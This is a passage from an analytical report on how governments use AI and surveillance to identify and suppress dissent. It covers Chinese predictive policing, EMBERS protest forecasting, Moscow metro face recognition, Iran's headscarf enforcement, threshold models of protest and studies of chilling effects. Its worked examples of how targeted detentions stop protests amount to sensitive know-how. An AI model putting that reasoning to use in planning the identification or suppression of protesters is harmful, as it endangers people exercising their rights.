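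These were plans, and NDTV Profit reports that there is no evidence Geedge has deployed the predictive system. The Indian newspaper Business Standard says the work appears to be at the research stage. Benson and Goldstein caution that the system's capabilities are unclear and that its predictions may be less accurate than its designers hope.

A shortage of chips seems to have slowed the project. In documents from 2024, Geedge's researchers mention "GPU limitations", meaning they had too few of the processors that run AI models. They then turned towards knowledge graphs, databases that store links such as who called whom, and looked for ways to get more out of the Nvidia chips they had. Benson and Goldstein attribute much of the shortage to American export controls and argue for stricter ones. The timing fits, but they also describe a surge in demand from other Chinese companies, which would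 also have made chips scarce.

According to Business Standard, American officials told reporters that Geedge has enough chips for its current products but would probably need more advanced ones for the most ambitious version, especially if it added phone calls or video. The documents end in 2024, so they offer little evidence of what the company could do with the much better models now available. Business Standard also reports that Chinese police forces are racing to use the Chinese model DeepSeek in other predictive policing systems.

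Better models could reduce errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, but the share of flags that are right depends on the error rate. If the phone test wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, about half its flags would be right. A language model might get closer to that rate by taking into account that the waitress works on the square where the protest took place. It couldn't remove every error, because some innocent people leave the same records as organisers, and no record can show whether someone will join a protest before they have decided.

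Organisers would still be rare in normal times. They would become easier to find during an uprising, when it may be too late. If 100,000 of the country's 10 million adults were taking part, half of the original phone test's flags would be correct. But it would flag 198,000 people, probably far more than the police could arrest.

People would also keep changing their behaviour to avoid the software. The authorities in Xinjiang countered this by treating hiding as suspicious. The reasons for detention on the Aksu list include repeatedly switching off a phone and going missing for periods. This makes evasion more dangerous than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. It also creates new false positives, because people switch off their phones for many other reasons.

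Better models don't help when the labels are false. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials hide trouble when their superiors demand stability and exaggerate it when their superiors demand vigilance. A model trained on the arrests that Xinjiang officials made to fill quotas would learn to classify drunkards and quarrelsome neighbours as extremists. If its developers tested it on more arrests by the same officials, it would look accurate.

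### Forecasting protests

Protests are much easier to predict than individual opponents, partly because protests are more common. The best-tested system is EMBERS, supported by IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence services. It used news, blogs, tweets, food prices and exchange rates from ten Latin American countries and issued live forecasts from November 2012, according to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014). Each forecast gave a date, a city, the kind of people who would protest and the type of event. MITRE, an independent organisation, compared the forecasts with a list of events its staff had compiled from newspapers.

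Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report the results:

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that matched an event | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Share of events that had a matching forecast | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Average quality of the match, out of 4 | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Average lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |

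Forecasting protests involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed events as flagging individuals. Between months 12 and 24, EMBERS issued far fewer false alarms but missed more events. Its developers let users choose the balance, since some analysts wanted as many warnings as possible to sort through themselves, while others wanted only the most reliable ones.

These scores look far better than the 1% in the example of the organisers partly because the base rates are very different. The ten countries had hundreds of protests and similar events every month, so a system could score many hits by predicting that events would continue at the same rate. A simple model that did this, using the rate over the previous three months, made a little over half as many perfect forecasts as EMBERS in 2013. The lead times can also overstate how much warning EMBERS gave, because they run up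 to the day a newspaper reported the event. Under the scoring rule that Muthiah and colleagues describe, a forecast could count even if EMBERS issued it after the protest had begun, as long as no newspaper had reported it yet.

Many of EMBERS's successful forecasts came from reading announcements of protests. Organizers of a large march have to tell people where and when to come, and one part of EMBERS searched news and social media for these announcements. That part produced about 68% of the forecasts during the huge Brazilian protests of June 2013. News and blogs gave earlier warning than social media, but without social media EMBERS found a third fewer events.

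EMBERS failed to predict the start of the 2013 protests, which followed a rise in bus fares, although it captured their later growth. It also underestimated the Brazilian demonstrations of March 2015, which drew about a million people, because its date-reading software handled Portuguese badly. In Mexico it predicted nationwide protests for 1 December 2014, but missed their size and the cities involved, possibly because Twitter users wrote the date as "#1Dmx".

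A modern language model would probably understand both the Portuguese dates and the hashtag, but the bus fares are a harder problem. Muthiah and colleagues explain that people may be frustrated for years before an event sets off a protest, and that a forecaster has to distinguish the events that will from the many that won't. This fits Kuran's argument that revolutions will keep surprising people.

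Newer studies have made progress mostly on easier versions of the problem. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) tested models that predicted the next day's protest activity during the 2024 uprising that brought down Bangladesh's government. The best model explained nearly 65% of the variation on days outside its training data. But it predicted activity within a revolt that had already started, and data from one short uprising can't show that the method would work elsewhere.

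The strongest predictor in Bangladesh was recent violence against protesters. That doesn't prove the violence caused more protest, since police may also use more force when a movement is growing. But if it did, a ruler could make further protests less likely by restraining his police.

Researchers are also trying to forecast unrest much further ahead and with newer tools. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), a study of roadblocks in Bolivia, cites work by Hlatshwayo and Redl that used hundreds of social and economic indicators to predict unrest a year in advance. It also notes that nobody had measured how much AI analysis of press reports improves forecasts of these roadblocks over a model based on their past timing. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tests how well language models predict whether violence in a region will rise or fall and how many people will die. It compares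 forecasts based only on what the models learned in training with forecasts that also use outside information.

A government can use a protest forecast to address a grievance before people protest. Muthiah and colleagues hope forecasting systems will make this easier, and might even help some dictatorships make a peaceful transition to democracy by showing rulers what citizens really want. They acknowledge that governments of any kind could also abuse these systems. The police could use the same forecast to close a square or detain the organisers the night before a protest.

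Protest forecasts can also name individuals. EMBERS generated a short explanation for each forecast from the articles and posts behind it. A sample warning of a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014 listed the "major players", including the Venezuelan opposition leader Leopoldo López.

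## What states do to the people they identify

Leopoldo López, whom EMBERS listed as a "major player", surrendered to police at a rally on the day of the forecast protest, and a court later sentenced him to almost 14 years in prison. He was one of Venezuela's best-known politicians, so the authorities did not need software to find him. Identification matters more for people who are not well known, most of whom face milder consequences than López did.

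### From a warning to a prison sentence

| Response | What officials need to know | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Warning visit or call | A name, an address or phone number, and some sign of dissent | The person and their household |
| Loss of benefits or travel | An identity number that matches a benefit or border register | The person and their dependants |
| Dismissal | Where the person works, and an employer who will obey | Colleagues, who may never learn the reason |
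| Loss of a visa | Nationality and visa record | The person, and the public if agents make an arrest |
| Detention before an event | The person's face or location that day | Passers-by, who see only a police stop |
| Prosecution afterwards | Evidence of a particular act | Anyone who follows the trial |

The order is rough, since losing a job can hurt more than an afternoon in a police station. Only prosecution normally requires evidence that a person did something. Governments can use the milder responses with much worse information, because a mistake does them less harm. For example, a police force might well telephone 100 innocent people for every organiser, even though it could never jail innocent people at that rate.

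Governments can dismiss opponents from their jobs without using AI to identify them. In 2004 Venezuela's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez, and distributed them to officials in a simple computer program called Maisanta. According to research cited in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021), earnings fell by 5% among the voters identified as his opponents, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

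Milder punishments are also harder for other people to see. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) argues that many Chinese citizens support digital monitoring partly because they don't know about the targeted, hidden repression that goes with it.

### Buying off everyone or punishing a few

A ruler who can't tell opponents from other people has to treat them alike. Xu argues that such a ruler will rely on co-optation, which means gaining people's support or silence by giving them money, services, jobs or status. In Xu's theory, the ruler provides services open to everyone, such as clinics and schools. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the ruler can switch to targeted repression, which means punishing selected individuals, and spend less on everyone else.

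Xu divides opponents into radicals, who organise protests and would be expensive to win over, and moderates, who are cheaper to satisfy. A protest needs both. Suppose that a protest in some town would cost the ruler 100, and that a clinic costing 30 would keep the moderates at home. Sending the police after the radicals costs only 10, but it prevents the protest only if they find the right people, which happens with probability d. The expected cost of repression is then:

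10 + 100(1 − d)

If d is 50%, repression costs 60 and the ruler builds the clinic. If d is 90%, repression costs 20 and he sends the police instead. He switches once d passes 80%. The residents are no more hostile in the second case, but they don't get the clinic because the police have better records.

These numbers are hypothetical, and Xu's theory applies only to a stable dictatorship without easy money from oil or other resources, which it could use to buy off individuals. The theory also assumes that punishing people indiscriminately would do the ruler more harm than good, and that bribing radicals one by one seldom works because either side can break the deal later. Finally, it assumes that the ruler uses what he learns to find opponents. If he addressed their grievances instead, as Muthiah and colleagues hoped, spending might rise.

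### The evidence from Chinese counties

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance programme that reached different parts of China at different times. Its first phase gave police population databases, tools for monitoring the internet, and identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. A second phase added street cameras.

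The method is called difference-in-differences. If security spending rose by 50% in counties with the system and by 40% in counties without it, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points, provided that spending would otherwise have grown equally in both groups. In simplified form, Xu estimates β in:

outcome = county effect + year effect + β × (system completed) + controls

The county effect controls for lasting differences between places, and the year effect controls for changes that affect the whole country. For the first phase, Xu used budgets from 1994 to 2007 to compare counties in about 40 prefectures that had finished their systems by 2005 with counties in about 280 that had not. For the cameras, Xu used data on political detentions from 2006 to 2017 in about 2,860 counties, about 650 of which took part in a pilot.

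| Outcome | Estimated effect of surveillance |
|---|---|
| Public security spending | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Welfare spending | About 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Agriculture spending | About 10 million yuan lower per county |
| Education spending | No clear effect |
| New political prisoners per county each year | 0.095 more, against an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain output | 4.7% lower |
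| Welfare centres and school pupils | No clear effect |

The lower figure for security spending comes from a model that controls for the previous year's spending. Welfare spending grew more slowly where surveillance was in place, but it did not fall. The proportional increase in prisoners is large, but the number is small, at about one more per county every ten years, or roughly 60 a year across the pilot counties. The effect remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

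Xu also considers whether counties spent money on police that they would otherwise have spent on welfare. The drop in spending on services was about 60% larger than the rise in security spending, so a shift of money to police would not explain the whole drop. But the 60% figure seems to include the estimated change in education spending, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without education, the drop is about 40% larger than the rise. The estimates are also in yuan, so a few large, rich counties can influence them heavily.

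The first phase used almost no AI, which is the biggest limitation for judging AI's effect. Face recognition came later, and the study doesn't separate its effect from that of ordinary cameras. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper on China, criticises earlier research for treating visible cameras and identification by algorithms as one thing.

The comparison could also mislead. Xu counts a prefecture as finished if its police won a ministry award for excellent work on the project, and those police may have had ambitious chiefs who would have obtained bigger budgets anyway. Spending in the two groups had moved in parallel before, which makes this less likely, but there are only two years of data afterwards. The prisoner records come from human rights organisations, are incomplete, and don't show which prisoners the system helped to find. By 2017 the difference in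 arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

### Preventive detention in the Moscow metro

In May 2022 Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee, stood alone in a Moscow square with an anti-war poster. A little over a week later he entered a metro station on his way to a protest, and police stopped him because the face recognition system had flagged him. They released him after a few hours but detained him again that evening, and again in June, August and September. They also visited his home twice to warn him against protesting.

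Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, published in March 2023, tells his story and reports that police preventively detained at least 141 people in 2022. The count comes from OVD-Info, an independent Russian human rights group. Police made 84 of these detentions on two public holidays, according to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one had understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them. Police held them for between 10 minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them. At least 12 signed a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement that they had been warned.

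Face recognition was essential here, because no officer could pick out a few dozen faces among all the passengers of a metro system. But it mostly found people the police already knew. Most of the 29 had joined earlier protests, and officers had arrested some of them there. Reuters' *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (2023) describes a courier, Sergei Pinchuk, whom police had previously fined for a protest outside the Kremlin. He saw about ten pictures of himself on an officer's device, apparently from metro cameras on different dates.

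It is harder to tell how much the software contributed to prosecutions after protests. OVD-Info counted 454 detentions after protests in 2021, 363 of them after a single rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on 21 April. OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters* attributes the rise to both face recognition and the monitoring of social networks. OVD-Info later reported 595 known cases in which the authorities used face recognition against dissenters. That total equals the 454 detentions plus the 141 preventive detentions, so it may include people whom police found through their posts.

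Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and found that cameras played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. In most of the cases that relied on surveillance, officers used city footage to identify people, but only "several" cases directly mention a face recognition algorithm, according to Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*. About 90% of 153 appeals against guilty verdicts failed.

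### Russian cases in 2026

Moscow now has about 300,000 cameras, according to Infobae's *Vigilancia centralizada* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times. The article describes Vlad, a 28-year-old photographer who received a summons to a military medical examination in March through the government's services app, which also told him that he could not leave Russia until he complied. He stopped using the metro for fear of the cameras, but the travel ban required only a register and an app. Police had already used the metro's cameras against men avoiding the draft. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cites reports that they detained at least seven in a month.

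In April 2026, police in St Petersburg stopped the singer Dmitry Galyaminsky because a facial recognition system had mistaken him for Dmytro Gordon, a Ukrainian journalist on Russia's wanted list. Officers pulled his hair to see whether he was wearing a wig, then let him go. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition System to Track Ukrainians Wanted for Arrest* cites the incident as a sign that Russia has added wanted Ukrainians to the system's database.

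Many Russian prosecutions need no such technology. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Court Upholds Prison Term for Teenage Girl Who Hung Up Posters* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a court upheld a four-year sentence for Eva Bagrova, aged 17, who had put up posters of anti-Kremlin fighters on a school noticeboard in St Petersburg. In July a judge in the same city jailed an election candidate for ten days over posts on the candidate's own social media account, which, like a school noticeboard, is easy to check.

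The number of cases is also a poor measure of what the cameras achieve. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) found that arrests at protests fell to a third of the previous year's number, while the average sentence in political cases had risen from six years in 2021 to eight. New prosecutions in the second quarter of 2026 were comparable to 2025, according to Political Prisoners Memorial's *Barometer of Repression* (2026). Arrests may have fallen because preventive policing works, or because prison sentences are enough to deter people from protesting without it.

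### Iran's cameras and reporting app

Iran uses identification to enforce its dress code for women as well as to find protesters. In April 2023 police began using cameras to look for women driving without a headscarf. By June they said they had sent almost a million warning texts, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts.

In March 2025, United Nations investigators described another method, an app called Nazer that police and approved members of the public use to report women seen without a headscarf in a vehicle. They enter the number plate, place and time, and the system texts the car's registered owner. Police can impound the car if the owner ignores the warning, even if the owner isn't the woman who was reported. Nazer doesn't need AI, because a person spots the woman and a vehicle register identifies the owner.

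Iran has bought more advanced tools too. Global Voices cites a February 2026 study by the campaign group Article 19 that lists China as a supplier of face recognition. It also cites an investigation by Le Monde and Forbidden Stories, which found that Iran had acquired FindFace, a Russian system. These purchases show what the police could do, but not how many women or protesters they have found with these tools.

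After nationwide protests broke out at the end of 2025, the government shut down the internet, and in January 2026 its security forces killed more than 3,000 people even by its own count. It did not rely on singling out individuals, which fits Xu's restriction of the theory to stable dictatorships. A ruler who fears immediate overthrow may no longer care whether the people his forces shoot are organisers.

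### Argentina's threat to protesters' benefits

In December 2023 Javier Milei's new government in Argentina announced that people who blocked streets during protests would lose their welfare payments. The threat came two days before the first large march against his spending cuts. Officials said police would film offenders, forbade marchers to cover their faces, and opened a telephone line for claimants whom organisers had pressured to attend.

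The government had to identify a protester and then find that person in the benefit register. Face recognition could identify protesters, but a judge had ruled the city of Buenos Aires's live system unconstitutional in 2022, so the plan depended mainly on ordinary filming, police checks and informants. The plan is better evidence of how easily a government can use a welfare database to penalize people than of what AI has done. It also complicates Xu's theory, in which general benefits go to everyone, because officials who can withdraw one person's payment can use welfare as punishment.

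### American student visas

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. Later that month Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had revoked perhaps more than 300 visas. Immigration agents also arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza.

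The best evidence suggests that officials found such people by much simpler methods. At a trial in July 2025, a Homeland Security official testified that his analysts had looked into more than 5,000 people listed by Canary Mission, a website that publishes the names of pro-Palestinian activists. Öztürk had signed her article. AI may have helped search for others, but private campaigners and human analysts were enough to produce a long list.

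The courts have disagreed about what protection these people have. A federal judge ordered Öztürk's release in May 2025, after she had spent six weeks in detention. In September Judge William Young ruled in Boston that officials had violated the constitutional right to free speech by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian views. In January 2026 he limited the remedy to members of the academic associations that had sued. That same month an appeals court ruled against Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident and activist at Columbia University whom agents had held for more than three months. It found that the court that freed him lacked jurisdiction because he had to go through the immigration courts first.

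These rulings concerned arrests and deportations. A student who loses her visa quietly, or deletes her posts to keep it, has no arrest for a judge to review. Three trade unions challenged the monitoring of posts itself in a separate lawsuit in October 2025.

### Reaching people abroad

Exiles are harder to punish because the police who want them can't simply arrest them. A government can still watch them online, threaten them when they travel and pressure their relatives at home. In July 2023 Hong Kong's police offered HK$1 million for information leading to the arrest of Nathan Law, and then questioned his parents and brother, whom they could identify from a family register alone.

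Roman Evseev left Russia for Georgia in 2022 and returned briefly in December 2025. According to his account in OC Media's *FSB in Vladikavkaz targets Russian anti-war activist in Georgia*, officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, showed him videos of an anti-war rally he had attended in Tbilisi and told him to name other participants. They threatened him with prosecution until he signed a pledge of secret cooperation and chose an alias, much as Stasi informers did. If the account is accurate, the FSB had footage from abroad but still wanted someone to identify the people in it and perhaps report on them later.

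AI could reduce that need. In *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, Harrison and Wisniak (2026) warn that AI agents can watch exile communities around the clock, connect anonymous accounts to people and map who knows whom. They mention an Egyptian system that reportedly scans several social networks and messaging services for 26 topics, including calls to protest. But they say such practices are inherently difficult to document, and their list mixes tools that governments have used with tools they could use. A more concrete example is a reported Chinese smear campaign in 2025 that used a deepfake video against Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur activist in the United States.

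Governments can also find people abroad by sharing surveillance systems. OVD-Info reports that Kyrgyzstan, a common refuge for Russians fleeing the draft, joined Russia's face recognition system in 2023, so cameras there can be used to search for people on Russia's wanted list. If a refugee is identified in such a country, their safety depends on whether the local police act on the match.

### Acting on the list

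In June 2022 officers in the Moscow metro detained a journalist named Ivanov, knowing only that the facial recognition system had flagged him, according to the International Press Institute's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists*. His outlet later worked out that the reference picture came from its own Telegram post about his release from an earlier detention. The software had made the officers' task so simple that nobody had to convince them he was dangerous. But officers still had to be at the station, walk up to him and hold him for several hours.

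The police labour needed for each detention limits how far preventive detention can grow. If each one occupies two officers for three hours, the 43 detentions police made on Russia's National Day in 2022 took 258 hours of work. Detaining the 70,000 people who marched in Leipzig in October 1989 would have taken 420,000 hours, or 52,500 officers working an eight-hour shift. Software could add those 70,000 names to a list with little extra labour.

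Police can also detain large numbers of people without a list of targets. In 2026 they detained more than 200 young people near Moscow's Kitay-Gorod metro station, a meeting place for youth subcultures. The Kyiv Independent's *Moscow youth raids spark mobilization fears as Russia struggles to recruit soldiers* describes the sweep as indiscriminate.

Agencies sometimes disagree about how to use the technology. A Russian official told The New York Times that the digital ministry clashes with the FSB, which prefers traditional methods of control even when they damage digital services built over many years. In March 2026 the authorities cut mobile internet in much of central Moscow for more than two weeks, and several of the city's digital services stopped working. Iran's government had more reason to hold back. In December 2024 it suspended a stricter headscarf law that parliament had passed,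 although it had the cameras, vehicle register and app to identify women who would break it.

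## Effects on protest and public compliance

When rulers detain a protest organiser, they are usually more worried about the people who might have followed her than about the organiser herself. Monitoring can stop those people from protesting by helping the authorities remove whoever would have gone first, or by convincing everyone else that few people will turn up. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly in China.

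### How one arrest can stop a protest

Granovetter (1978) explained riots by giving each person a threshold, the share of the group they would have to see join before they joined too. Instigators, as he called them, have a threshold of zero and riot even if nobody else does. The clerks in Kuran's office also had thresholds, since each needed to see a certain number of colleagues speak first.

Suppose 100 people will each join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts alone, the person with a threshold of 1 joins her, then the person with a threshold of 2 joins them, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If the police detain the person with a threshold of 1 beforehand, the instigator remains alone because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters. That one arrest reduces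 the protest from 100 people to one without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

That result depends on having exactly one person at each threshold. Suppose instead that a town has 1,000 people, ten with each threshold from 0 to 99. If the police detain one person with a threshold of 1, the ten instigators still go out, everyone who needs to see ten people or fewer joins them, and eventually all the other 999 people protest. Stopping this protest with the fewest detentions means detaining all ten instigators. If the police miss one, the people with a threshold of 1 join her and the protest grows as before. A police force with a 90% chance of finding each instigator, independently of the others, would find all ten only 35% of the time. With a 99% chance, it would find them all 90% of the time, so a small improvement in identification could greatly increase the chance of stopping the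 protest.

A protest survives arrests when more people are ready to join at each step than the next step requires. A large town doesn't guarantee this. In a town of 1,000, suppose ten people will join without seeing anyone else protest, ten more will join once they see 10 protesters, another ten once they see 20, and so on up to 990. Arresting one person from the second group would stop the protest at 19 people, one fewer than the third group needs to see.

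Chance can also protect a protest. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group's membership. In the example with 100 people, suppose the person with a threshold of 40 joins the instigator on a whim after the arrest. There are now two protesters, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins, then the person with a threshold of 3, and so on. The protest grows to 40 people before it stalls, and another person joining on a whim could restart it.

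An arrest can also change the thresholds of people who hear about it. If it angers everyone in the group of 100 enough to lower their thresholds by one, the person who was waiting to see two people protest needs to see only one, and all 99 who are still free end up protesting. If it frightens everyone enough to raise their thresholds by one, even the instigator stays home.

The model can't predict whether anger at repression will increase protest more than fear reduces it. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites research suggesting that indiscriminate repression can provoke a backlash that strengthens the opposition. The Polish communities with more secret police officers also protested more. A government that knows who the organisers are can quietly visit one of them, which gives fewer people a reason to be angry than a mass arrest does.

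### Whether people who feel watched protest less

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action because they think someone is watching them. This effect is hard to study because people who fear surveillance may also hide their views from researchers. Karpa (2026) writes that there is still little empirical evidence on how digital surveillance affects the expression of political views.

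Xu, in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, tried to reduce this problem by giving paper questionnaires to 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. The respondents read about a university that had forced students out of a new dormitory into a run-down one and refused to refund the difference in price. Its students were considering a complaint to the Ministry of Education, and those who took part risked interrogation and a mark on their record. Some respondents then read that the university used student informers, some that it monitored students digitally, and some that it didn't know who was taking part.

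Most of the students answered the same questions before and after learning about the surveillance. The table shows how much their answers changed compared with the answers of students who read that the university didn't know.

| Outcome | Average answer | Effect of informers | Effect of digital monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow residents (0 to 10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0 to 10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | No clear effect |
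| Willingness to join the complaint (1 to 4) | 2.3 | No clear effect | −0.28 |
| Share of other students expected to join | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

Both kinds of surveillance greatly reduced how many people students expected to join. In the threshold model, someone who expects a small crowd stays home even if her own opinion and courage haven't changed. Xu also tried to separate the causes statistically, and found that surveillance discouraged students mainly by making them expect fewer others to join, while loss of trust played little part. That conclusion is less certain than the figures in the table, because a pessimistic student may both expect a low turnout and be unwilling to join, and Xu could control only for characteristics the questionnaire asked about.

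In an experiment with students, digital monitoring did less damage to trust than informers did, and no clear damage to approval of the authorities. The Stasi's informers seem to have reduced trust for decades. If software can discourage protest without causing as much resentment, a ruler has less reason to limit its use, and Xu suggests that this helps explain why digital surveillance has spread so quickly. But part of the difference may come from the wording of the experiment. The text about informers reminded students of betrayal and of people trading secrets for personal gain, which would put most readers off.

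The complaint was also hypothetical, online and about housing. Xu argues that surveillance that deters students from a fairly safe complaint should deter other people even more from riskier political protest. That may be right for people with mild grievances, but people who have lost a relative or a home may be harder to deter.

Xu found some support in the aftermath of the August 2015 explosions in the port of Tianjin, which killed 173 people. Online surveillance and censorship in China increased tenfold immediately afterwards. The explosions happened during a national survey of nearly 11,000 people. Respondents surveyed just after the explosions were less confident about speaking freely and petitioning the government than those surveyed just before, but they trusted other people just as much.

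Approval of the regime also fell, which Xu attributes mostly to the accident. The accident could also explain the loss of confidence in petitions, since people may doubt that a government that failed to prevent a port explosion would listen to them. However, people felt less secure about speech and petitions in provinces with more pilot counties for the Golden Shield surveillance programme, which makes surveillance a more plausible cause.

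### How people react when they learn about monitoring

Xu and colleagues tested whether Chinese citizens' support for digital monitoring depends on not knowing about the repression behind it. In a study of 750 students in three Chinese regions, they told some students how the authorities could repress people using the social credit system, a set of schemes that reward or punish people and companies for their conduct. Support for the system fell significantly. Emphasising that the system helps maintain social order did not raise support, perhaps because the students had already heard that from the government.

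*Knowing Is Disturbing* describes a similar survey experiment in China, along with 50 interviews. Information about digital surveillance and censorship made people only slightly more upset, but it greatly reduced their positive emotions. People who lose their enthusiasm for a system may still put up with it, so this is weaker evidence that they would resist.

The kind of monitoring also matters. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people and asked whether they accepted four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public areas. They also examined how people reacted when aware that the state intended to control them. They conclude that a government that goes too far with technology may provoke public resistance. However, the experiments didn't measure what people went on to do, and answering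 a survey is much easier and safer than joining a protest.

Monitoring can't scare people out of protesting if they don't know about it, but telling everyone about it reduces support for the ruler. Warning only the likely organisers avoids some of this loss of support, as long as the ruler knows who they are and they don't tell too many others.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether face recognition reduces unrest. They compared China's prefectures, the level of government between counties and provinces, quarter by quarter. They counted 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. To measure government purchases of AI, they searched almost three million contracts from 2013 to 2019 for orders from 7,837 face recognition companies.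 In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

Police bought more face recognition technology and high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, face recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest, so police seem to have been responding to it rather than preparing for it.

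As with the Stasi's informers, a simple comparison of places would therefore mislead. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. They took 18 measurements, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather makes no difference on a day when nobody plans to protest, so the strongest predictors mostly combined local weather with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day.

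They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI) + prefecture effect + quarter effect

Here "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather, and "AI" is the stock of security contracts up to the previous quarter. All variables are in standard deviations from the average. The effect of weather on unrest is b + c × AI, with b estimated at 0.92 and c at −0.23. A one-unit rise in weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 units in a prefecture with an average stock of contracts (AI = 0), and by 0.69 units, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation above average (AI = 1).

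Face recognition seems to have reduced the extra unrest that favourable conditions set off, with hardly any effect on the usual level. The estimate for a, the effect of AI in average weather, was only −0.008, so the result doesn't mean that AI cut unrest overall by a quarter. This is roughly what the threshold model would lead us to expect, because removing a few people matters most when a protest is about to spread. Given the standard error that Beraja and colleagues report, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

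The effect was larger where police had bought both AI and many cameras. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combined stock reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by more than half. Cameras without AI did not reduce unrest.

### The placebo test and the news reports

Prefectures that buy AI might be better run, which could itself reduce unrest. To check this, Beraja and colleagues ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one, using AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and banks. The estimate was about a fifth as large as the original (−0.04) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This makes better government a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the margins of error for the two estimates overlap.

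Beraja and colleagues also checked whether an earlier protest changed how people responded to the weather, but found no such pattern. Accounting for police recruitment barely changed the result.

The reliance on news reports is a bigger weakness. If police forces with more AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news, GDELT would show a fall in unrest even if unrest had not fallen. Also, only about a quarter of the events in an average three-month period were protests. The rest were demands, such as for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott.

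Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that counts from other sources, such as the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, are very similar. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably don't treat alike. This makes censorship unlikely to explain the whole effect. But a protest that police break up before any journalist hears of it looks the same in GDELT as one that never began. The study therefore can't show how often the software deterred protests and how often it helped police break them up.

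### Fewer recruits and more software

Police forces hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs instead of patrolling. This is rare direct evidence that monitoring software can replace some of the people a ruler depends on. But it covers only new recruits, and a force that hires fewer people may still be growing. Xu's county study found that spending on public security rose where surveillance expanded, so police may be spending more on equipment and analysts than they save on patrols. Governments also have to supervise the people who remain, including grid workers, local staff in China who each watch a group of households.

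The purchases also helped the companies that sold the software. Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first security contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after the contract, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to begin exporting than companies whose first contracts in such prefectures came from other public bodies.

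A police contract gives an AI company income and access to large amounts of government data, which it can use to develop other products. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can strengthen each other, because unrest leads police to buy AI, the sales help companies improve it, and the improved AI gives the government more control. Exports could extend this control to governments that can't develop the software themselves.

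The number of products is a rough measure of progress. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the products are generally small inventions. They could not tell whether the growth of face recognition drew people and money away from other kinds of AI. Within face recognition, they found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

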